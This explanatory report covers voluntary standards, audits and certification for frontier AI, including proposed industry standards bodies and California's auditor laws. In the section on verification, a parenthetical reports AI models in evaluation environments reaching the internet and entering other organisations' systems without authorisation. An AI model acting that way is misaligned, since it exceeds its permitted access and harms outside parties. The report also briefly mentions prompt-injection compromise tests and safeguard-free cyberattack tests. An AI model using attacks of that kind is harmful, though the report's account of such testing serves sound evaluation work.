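# Voluntary standards bodies and audit programmes for frontier AI evaluation

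## What voluntary standards and audits are

Voluntary standards and audits are a way of checking companies when no law requires the check. An organisation sets out in a standard what a company should do or how it should test its products. The company then lets an outside auditor compare its work with the standard, and other people rely on the auditor's findings. Appliance makers, food producers and software firms already work under such arrangements. Since 2023, AI companies, professional bodies and some governments have been trying to build them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

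The companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, and they do much of the testing of their own models for dangerous abilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with 48 authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that readers of published results can rarely tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. Several of those authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to gain from more auditing. But the developers' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, concedes a related problem: without common technical standards, assessors design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare.

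### The parts of a scheme

In an audit scheme, a standards body publishes a standard, which is a set of requirements or methods for checking a product, process or organisation. An accreditor then examines the firms that want to do audits and decides which are competent and independent enough. An auditor from one of the approved firms examines the developer. Others act on the result without seeing the developer's records, such as a bank choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care, or a regulator deciding whom to inspect.

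An organisation also has to write the rules that connect these steps, including how often audits happen, what the auditor must publish and what happens after a failure. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this organisation the scheme owner. Trade associations, consumer organisations, purchasing agencies, standards bodies and regulators can all be scheme owners. A government agency owns ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient products. Manufacturers can choose whether to join, but the label depends on certification by independent firms, and the agency also uses private firms to monitor products already on sale.

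A fault in an early layer passes into every later one. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested against an electrical safety standard that covers only the cord. An accredited laboratory could honestly find that the pot conforms, and the heating element could still start a fire. An AI standard would have the same gap if it required tests of a model on its own when customers use it with a web browser and a code interpreter attached.

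"Standard" can mean two kinds of document here, which people often confuse. One sets out what the developer must do, while the other covers what evidence the auditor must collect, how to stay impartial and what to report. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish auditing standards from standards for audits, and add that neither need involve regulation.

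A developer's safety framework is its own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. It is not a standard under the international definition that Carnahan and Phelps quote, because it has neither consensus nor the approval of a recognised body. An auditor can still check whether the developer complies with it. Much early auditing will probably take this form, because safety frameworks already exist and there are few agreed standards.

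Audits appeal to the people who rely on them because one check can serve many of them. Brundage and colleagues compare this to cloud computing, where standardised assurance reports spared each customer from having to inspect the data centre. Insurers have a more pressing need, as some now exclude AI-related harms from their policies because they lack the data to price them.

### One claim, five activities

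Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and accreditation are all relevant to that claim, but each establishes something different.

Evaluation is the broadest term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. For example, the developer might give the model forty capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and find that it solves twelve. That is an evaluation result, but the number alone doesn't show whether the claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to ask whether such exercises test real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. This concern is well founded. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment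 in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes tests that reliably measure what assessors want as notoriously hard to build.

Verification means checking whether a claim is true. An outsider can rerun the forty exercises with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Forum, reruns often turn up subtle problems, such as a mistake in the original set-up or a score that shifts when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Reruns also require a near-identical copy of the model and full notes on the original procedure, both of which are hard to obtain. A matching result would confirm only that the model solved twelve exercises. To judge whether this shows that the model "cannot give serious help", the verifier has to check the developer's reasoning. The Forum lists common errors in such reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence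 of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will not try simple ways round a safeguard. The verifier may also use a different method from the developer's. If the model solves thirty exercises once a skilled tester gives it better tools, the claim is doubtful even if the original count was accurate.

(A developer of a leading model would have difficulty making this particular claim in late 2026. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models, running in evaluation environments, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The likelier claim now is that safeguards stop users from getting such help. The five activities apply to it in the same way.)

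An audit examines the company as well as its claim. The international standards vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps follow defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering records and other information and judging how far they meet stated requirements. In the cyber example, the auditor would want to know whether the developer released the same version it had tested, whether its safety framework called for further tests, who approved the release, and whether a launch date pressured the safety team to narrow its work. The auditor can't learn this from a test score and needs internal documents and interviews with staff, which is why Brundage and colleagues include access to non-public information in their definition of a frontier AI audit. They also propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit justifies.

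The two vocabularies differ on what an audit delivers. Carnahan and Phelps treat an audit, like a laboratory test, as a way to gather evidence on which someone else may later base a formal statement, while Brundage and colleagues treat the auditor's own conclusion as the product. Readers of an "audit report" on an AI company need to know which meaning applies, because a report in the NIST sense may contain no overall verdict.

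Certification is an outside body's formal declaration, after reviewing the evidence, that a named thing meets a named standard. This step is still largely hypothetical for the cyber claim, because prescribed standards for this work do not yet exist, according to the Forum's account of its own members' practices. A certificate would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. Older industries handle change through surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks while the certificate is valid. In the United States, for example, private certifiers of radio equipment must draw samples from suppliers or the market, test them again and report each year to the Federal Communications Commission.

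Accreditation comes before the audit and assesses the auditor, not whether the cyber claim is true. An accreditor checks whether the audit firm has competent assessors (in this case, people who know how real intrusions work), sound methods and enough independence to report bad news. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with an international standard, and many also evaluate one another.

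### First, second and third parties

Standards specialists classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product, as when a developer runs its own cyber tests. In a second-party check, a buyer or someone else with an interest in using the product examines it, as when a hospital group tries to break a model before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the maker and those user interests, such as a laboratory with no stake in the sale.

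All three parties may run tests. According to the table in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, only the maker can issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, a company's statement that its product meets the requirements, and only third parties can certify or accredit. Most of what frontier developers publish about safety resembles a supplier's declaration, usually without an agreed standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps write that such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter bad products, or where someone can pull a bad product from the market. A model capable of serious cyberattacks doesn't meet the first condition, and it doesn't meet the last one either once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

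Buyers' checks help less than they might because buyers test for their own problems. A large bank can demand access and test hard, but it won't look for risks to others, such as an attack on a hospital. Third parties are free of the conflict of interest, but most of them work from public information and the public product, while the people with full access work for the company. Brundage and colleagues point out this gap and propose audits intended to combine independence with access.

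### Consensus standards bodies

Almost anyone can write a standard, including a single company. US federal policy favours one sort of author, the voluntary consensus standards body. In OMB's *Revised Circular A-119* (2016) the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, lists five attributes of such a body's process:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and the procedures are transparent.
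- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: participants get published procedures, notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to one another's objections and an impartial way of resolving conflicts.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous, after fair consideration of objections.

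These demands are more modest than they sound. The appeals requirement covers only procedure, so a participant who thinks the committee got the science wrong has no guaranteed remedy. An earlier draft of the circular would have required openness "at all stages" and "full access" to other participants' views, but OMB softened both after commenters objected to the burden. The final circular does tell agencies to consider membership fees and modes of participation, which can keep small firms and public interest groups out of a formally open process.

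Balance is the attribute most at risk in frontier AI, because a few developers employ many of the relevant experts and control access to the leading closed models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are setting up a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. The authority would have to be balanced before its documents counted as consensus standards under OMB's definition.

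### What "voluntary" can mean

The "voluntary" in "voluntary consensus standard" describes how the standard was written, not whether companies must follow it. A 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use such standards in purchasing and regulation instead of standards the government has written for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that does otherwise must report its reasons. A standard that companies and outsiders drafted together can therefore become a condition of selling to the government, or part of a binding rule.

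"Voluntary" may mean that a company can choose whether to take part. California's 2026 laws are voluntary in this sense for developers, but they place requirements on auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that no developer needs an audit to do business in the state. But from January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering first, and the governor has since ordered officials to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. A further tier, for government-designated auditors called independent verification organisations, is optional for auditors too.

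A company that joins a voluntary programme can later lose the freedom to leave. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would share their models voluntarily at first, but once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Developers that signed up early would therefore help establish tests that they could not later opt out of if they wanted to deploy in the US.

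A commitment may also carry no penalties. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps losing a customer. That risk may be enough to make a firm that sells to banks keep its promise, but not a firm trying to release a model before a rival does.

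Some schemes are voluntary in name only. A developer can hardly refuse an audit if large buyers will not sign without a report, or if an insurer charges twice as much without one. Courts can add to the pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care for deploying frontier AI is still unsettled, and they expect audits to help companies show that they acted reasonably. If most of its competitors accept audits, a developer that declines may one day have to explain its decision to a judge. Under the California laws, an audit can already reduce liability for harms caused by AI.

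### Chronology

Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and another did so in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). California enacted SB 53 in 2025, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Brundage and colleagues published their audit proposal in January 2026. President Trump's executive order on frontier models followed in June, and Hassabis's proposal in July. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. OpenAI confirmed the standards-body project on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*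 (2026) dates the White House accord to 29 September and the federal Super Intelligence Force to 4 October. The Paris call for AI safety and security came in November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The accord's signatories met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

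## Choosing the body that writes the rules

A developer can honestly pass a weak standard, so it matters a great deal who writes it. The bodies that could write standards for frontier AI differ in who votes on the text, who pays for the work, how often the rules change and who can overrule them. In the table below, the entry for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is based on a plan, and the one for California's commission is based on a draft bill from June 2026.

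| Body | Who decides | Who pays | How often it revises | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one vote each | National members; sales of standards | Review at least every five years | No outside body, though each country decides whether to adopt |
| IEEE | A ballot of interested experts or companies | Fees and sales | At least every ten years | Its own standards board |
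| CEN and CENELEC | European national bodies, with weighted votes | Members, sales and EU grants | Review at least every five years | The European Commission can deny a standard legal effect |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | No fixed cycle | Nobody outside the membership |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Mostly industry, in the original proposal | Perhaps quarterly, in the original proposal | No government body, according to press reports |
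| AVERI | Its own staff and board | Donors | No fixed cycle | Nobody, but its proposals bind no one |
| Audit standards board, on the model of US accounting | Seven full-time members | Compulsory fees on listed companies | Continuously | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| California commission (draft) | Seven members, most of them the governor's appointees | The state | At least once a year | The legislature; the courts' role was unclear |

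### Committees, think tanks and standing boards

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, work through national delegations. A draft standard passes when two-thirds of the participating countries vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, ballots individual experts or companies instead. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, where the European Commission can request a standard to support a particular law and then decide whether following it counts as evidence of obeying that law. Three developers would struggle to control any of these votes, and US agencies already have instructions to prefer standards made this way.

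The drawback is that these bodies work slowly. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce, which holds these bodies up as a model, describes thousands of experts working in specialised committees over many years. Manheim and colleagues think AI moves too fast for standards that stay fixed between revisions. They point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT switched to a better underlying model and then became able to read and generate images. A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer. For example, a model that writes code might pose no bioweapons risk today but a real one once biological design software improves. They even call producing more fixed standards harmful, because inconsistent documents pile up and developers ignore them.

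One proposal is for a permanent audit standards board that would keep revising its methods, with developers, auditors, governments and people harmed by AI represented. The proposal's precedents include accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has seven full-time members, who vote on the rules that companies follow in their accounts. Listed companies fund it through compulsory fees, so no company can withdraw its funding over a rule it dislikes. A voluntary AI board would lack that protection unless developers committed funds several years ahead.

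The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, can move as fast as its members can agree, but those members are the companies an auditor would check. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is more independent of those companies. It is a non-profit think tank that wants audits of frontier developers to become universal, and it can publish a proposal whenever it likes. Its co-founder Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it will use only "soft pressure" to raise the quality of audits. No donor supplies most of its money, but its funders include some current and former employees of frontier developers, as well as Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813. Several developers have also offered it free use of their models. These ties don't show that AVERI is biased, but it isn't a disinterested party.

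Brundage's longer-term idea is an AI counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that inspects American financial auditors. It would pay more than government does to attract technical staff, and it could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The fines, at least, would probably need a statute.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious industry plan began as a proposal for something closer to a regulator. In June 2026 a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Demis Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

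On 14 July Hassabis published his alternative, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. Industry would supply most of the money. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above the threshold would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the threshold would be exempt. The tests would change perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told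 Axios that he wanted it to have a board with an independent majority and to be running before the end of the year.

The idea won support quickly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and a regular opponent of tech regulation, saw merit in it. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would make the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the overseer.

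Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In the week of 17 August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump, according to Politico reporting summarised in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also lobbied the president, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The three worried about who would sit on the body and about handing power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set up the body.

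The companies themselves have said little publicly since then. On 12 September Hassabis posted a reminder of his proposal for an industry-wide standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times.

Almost everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its report of 24 September. They gave the body's provisional name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a launch target of late 2026 or early 2027. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account of what they said, in Chinese. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The authority would support outside testing before release,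 write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing commitments, and qualify auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group had not settled on leaders either. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, among the people discussed for the top posts, but says the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. If she took the post and kept her job, she would be advising the authority that decides whether organisations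 like hers may audit developers.

Meta opposes the project. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products, without any private or public body governing the industry. The working group did not expect to assess Meta in the first round, though a sufficiently capable Meta model could come under the standards later. Meta did sign the White House accord on 29 September, along with xAI, Nvidia and the three planners. The accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued for. But it also commits the signatories to meet regularly to establish standards, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Those meetings could contribute to the authority's work or make it redundant. They may also give the companies some protection from antitrust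 claims, such as the suit already brought against four developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

By early December 2026 the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive, and Hassabis's original target of a working standards body by the end of the year now looks unlikely to be met. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he was the most prominent technology figure backing the Dumfries House Principles, guidelines that King Charles launched in London. The backers did not intend the guidelines to shape a future regulatory system.

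### How far the FINRA comparison goes

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, and the AI plan resembles it in that respect. But FINRA has power because firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong, and it can fine or expel them. An expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC oversees FINRA, approves its rule changes and hears appeals against its penalties.

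The planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have not settled how membership would work or what enforcement powers the body would have, and no government agency would oversee it, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A developer that disliked a rule could presumably leave and lose only the reputation that membership had brought.

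Hassabis's July version was much closer to the original. It had a federal overseer, and its tests would eventually have become compulsory for the US market. That requirement would have worked like compulsory membership and expulsion combined, though he mentions no power to fine in his essay. Nobody has explained how the body's authority would go from voluntary to compulsory without the federal part. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had already asked for a precise roadmap for that step when the government was still involved, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

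FINRA's record should also worry anyone copying it. Some years ago it gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted", as a warning to investors. In the first year it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest in finding fault. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. All of this happened even though the SEC supervises FINRA and public members outnumber industry members on its board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift" on such boards, where the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. If a regulator with compulsory membership and a federal supervisor has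 trouble being strict with the firms that fund it, a voluntary body whose members can leave will probably find it harder.

Unlike its counterparts in finance, a body with early access to every leading model would soon learn things about cyberweapons or pathogens that foreign governments would want to know. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and they want rules for classified findings in place before the first one arises. An authority without government ties would struggle to write such rules, let alone get security clearances for its staff.

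Constantin reports that in early September the White House was also considering a voluntary ratings scheme modelled on the Motion Picture Association's. This may be the more accurate comparison for what the three companies are now building. American law does not require films to have a rating, but many cinemas won't show unrated films. The AI authority would similarly need cloud providers, large customers or others to refuse untested models.

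Anthropic had asked for much more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

### California's commission

California put a public body in charge. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission inside a state agency. The governor would appoint five of the members:

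- a representative of an AI business with more than 100 workers
- a representative of an AI business with fewer than 100 workers
- an academic who has researched AI safety
- someone from civil society
- someone to represent workers' interests

The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose, would fill the other two seats. Industry would have two of the seven votes, and neither would have to go to a frontier developer, because companies that merely use AI would also qualify.

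The commission would write two tiers of standard. A minimum compliance standard would set out how to tell whether an AI system meets the requirements of state law. An advanced safety standard, applied by independent verification organisations, would set out how to tell whether the system goes substantially beyond those requirements, follows emerging best practice and achieves demonstrable results. The commission would have to review its standards at least once a year, a far faster pace than formal standards bodies manage.

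The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The objection has some merit, but the draft directed the commissioners to start from existing standards, convene working groups and accept proposals for advanced standards from outside experts. FASB also has seven members, and its rules cover companies in every industry, but its members work full time, have a large staff and deal with a single discipline. Seven commissioners with other jobs and little support would end up approving whatever their working groups sent them, so choosing the members of those groups would amount to choosing who writes the rules.

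The Chamber's procedural objection is harder to answer, because the draft did not make clear whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rule-making process, with public notice, comment and court review. Without that process, a standard could start to work like a regulation that nobody had a right to challenge. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by suggesting that the adoption of standards be tied to the normal process.

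The draft's description of the commission's membership and powers may be out of date. In July the bill's author agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. He also agreed to redefine the minimum standard in terms of operational effectiveness and internal controls, which shifts attention from the model towards the company. If a separate bill created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, that body would take over the work. The law that Governor Newsom signed in September still includes the independent verification organisations.

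### Would developers write rules to suit themselves?

Critics of industry-written standards say developers would go easy on themselves. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called the Hassabis plan "self-serving". Critics also make the seemingly opposite accusation that developers would be hard on everybody else. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes this case against the White House accord. The accord calls for internal monitoring, a verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and the big developers already have versions of all of them. If Congress later turned the list into law, the signatories would comply on the first day, while smaller rivals would have to start building these systems and teams. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise described the big developers' safety campaign as a moat. Some people in the industry have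 the same worry about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, especially for open-source developers.

A single rule can have little effect on a large company and still be hard on a small one. Google could easily meet a requirement to have a board committee on safety, perhaps without changing anything it does, but a twenty-person company that publishes open models would find it a burden.

The evidence that the three companies intend this is circumstantial. Some of their loudest critics also have interests, since Meta competes with them and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would also spare most small firms. But whoever picks the benchmarks decides which rivals must submit their models, and a developer could shift the threshold slightly without arguing for a weak test.

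Defenders of an industry role reply that only the developers know enough to write good tests. This is largely true at present. Nguyen and colleagues, who oppose industry control, agree that the relevant expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. The government has made its own shortage of experts worse, because an agency that rules out people who have worked at a frontier developer has few experts left to hire. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director left after about three months, according to Kahn.

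Still, the argument from knowledge justifies less than its supporters want. A standards body has good reason to take evidence from developers' engineers, and even to borrow some of them, but this doesn't justify giving their employers a vote on the result. Brokers know more about broking than the public members of FINRA's board do, yet they are a minority on the board. Hassabis himself expects the developers' help with test design to be temporary.

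Nguyen and colleagues would separate funding as well as votes. No AI company's money would go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Each developer would also commit funding and model access together for several years at a time, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The three companies could adopt this last condition without waiting for federal action. The commitment would matter because a standards body that can lose its budget or model access during a dispute has a strong reason to avoid disputes.

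## Writing a standard that an auditor can check

An honest and independent standards body can still write a useless standard. Under the requirement "The developer shall assess cyber risk before release", one developer could comply with a month of expert testing and another with a one-page memo, and an auditor would have no grounds for failing either.

### Process, method and outcome

A management standard sets out how a company must organise its work. For cyber risk, it might require a named executive who is responsible for the risk, a written testing procedure and a meeting to review the results before each release. The auditor reads the procedure, interviews the executive and checks the minutes. If all is in order, the auditor can conclude that the company has a process and follows it, but the company could still approve a dangerous model under that process.

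An evaluation-method standard sets out how to run and report a test. It might specify which version of the model to test, how to score the answers and which logs to keep. An auditor who finds that the developer followed it can conclude that the reported number is a fair measurement. But a developer can comply with the standard even if it measures a 40% failure rate and releases the model anyway.

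An outcome standard sets the result that a model or its safeguards must achieve. For example, it could limit a model's chance of compromise to 5% on a security test. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs such a test, using 15 attacks that try to take over a model through disguised malicious instructions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable, with a 94.3% chance of compromise, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. With a 5% limit, an auditor would fail the Nvidia model and pass Gemini 4 Argon.

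Customers and courts would learn most from an outcome standard, but it depends on how the outcome is measured and goes out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new tricks. A rule that an executive must take responsibility for cyber risk could stand for ten years. Setting a limit on failures also involves a value judgement, since measurement experts can find out whether a safeguard fails 2% or 5% of the time but have no special authority on how many failures the public should accept. The bodies now writing guidance have mostly avoided that judgement.

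### What the existing documents require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management standard for AI, and outside bodies can certify companies against it. A company must decide which activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and consider how its AI systems could affect people and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, and the company must justify leaving any out.

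The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though. The standard doesn't list dangerous abilities, require cyber or biological tests, or set a threshold above which a developer must hold a model back. A certificate therefore shows that a frontier developer manages risk systematically, but not that an outsider would find the remaining risk acceptable. The certificate may also cover only part of the business, such as a chatbot service but not the models that staff use internally, so readers should check its stated scope.

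NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is looser. It groups its suggestions under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST offers no certification. The framework calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft, sets out a four-stage method for designing those checks. The method starts from each organisation's own objectives, so two developers could both follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

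CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, writes guidance on methods. It is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In January 2026 it released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft notes that automated benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks. Breaking into a company's systems while its staff defend them does not meet those criteria.

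The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives outside evaluators more specific guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). An auditor could check much of it, such as the advice to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, compare automatic grading with human grading on a sample, and keep full logs with the model version and settings. But the guidance excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents on long tasks, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. A frontier developer needs all of these to judge whether a release is dangerous.

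The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments describes what its member companies do or have considered doing. Some of the advice is practical, such as rerunning tests when a model falls just below a danger threshold and reviewing test designs early enough to change them. But the Forum leaves developers to choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, so an auditor could not find a company in breach.

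The federal government also has a voluntary testing framework, but outsiders can't check whether anyone follows it. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, aims to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can apply. One layer of its specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors check them. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, a second adapts it to rate candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer configures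 it. Under Appia's plan, each company would show that its own part conforms, and the evidence would pass down the chain so that nobody had to demonstrate it again.

This could avoid a lot of duplicated work, but the specifications will need to state when a developer's evidence about a model stops being valid, for example once a customer gives the model new tools. At launch, Nemko Digital, part of a testing company that helped found Appia, described the criteria as "still taking form". Members write the specifications in working groups, and the 13 founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic.

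None of these documents sets a pass mark for a frontier model's dangerous abilities or for its safeguards.

### Making a requirement checkable

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop users from getting serious help with a cyberattack. The table shows one way to turn "assess cyber risk before release" into a requirement an auditor could check. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Checkable wording |
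|---|---|
| Threat | A person with ordinary programming skills and a standard paid account wants to break into a mid-sized company's network |
| Task set | The auditor draws 300 requests at random from a much larger pool, which an outside group wrote and the developer has never seen |
| Tools and effort | The model is the release version, with every tool and the highest reasoning setting that customers can buy; the tester may reword each request up to ten times |
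| Pass mark | No request gets working help, in the judgement of two security experts who do not work for the developer |
| Trials | 300, one per request; all ten rewordings belong to the same trial |
| Record | The developer keeps every transcript, the model version, all settings and the results of any earlier runs for three years |

The threat determines whether the test should include safeguards. In late 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave two OpenAI models a simulated company network to attack, with no human defenders and without the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Both succeeded, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A model could do that and still pass the test in the table, which measures what a customer can get the model to do rather than everything it is capable of. If a standard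 requires only a "cyber evaluation", the developer can pick whichever test brings better publicity.

The line on tools and effort prevents a developer from testing a weaker product than it sells. The International Network notes that higher reasoning effort generally improves performance, and that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. The standard also has to limit the tester's effort. Ten rewordings is a modest limit, and a determined criminal would try more.

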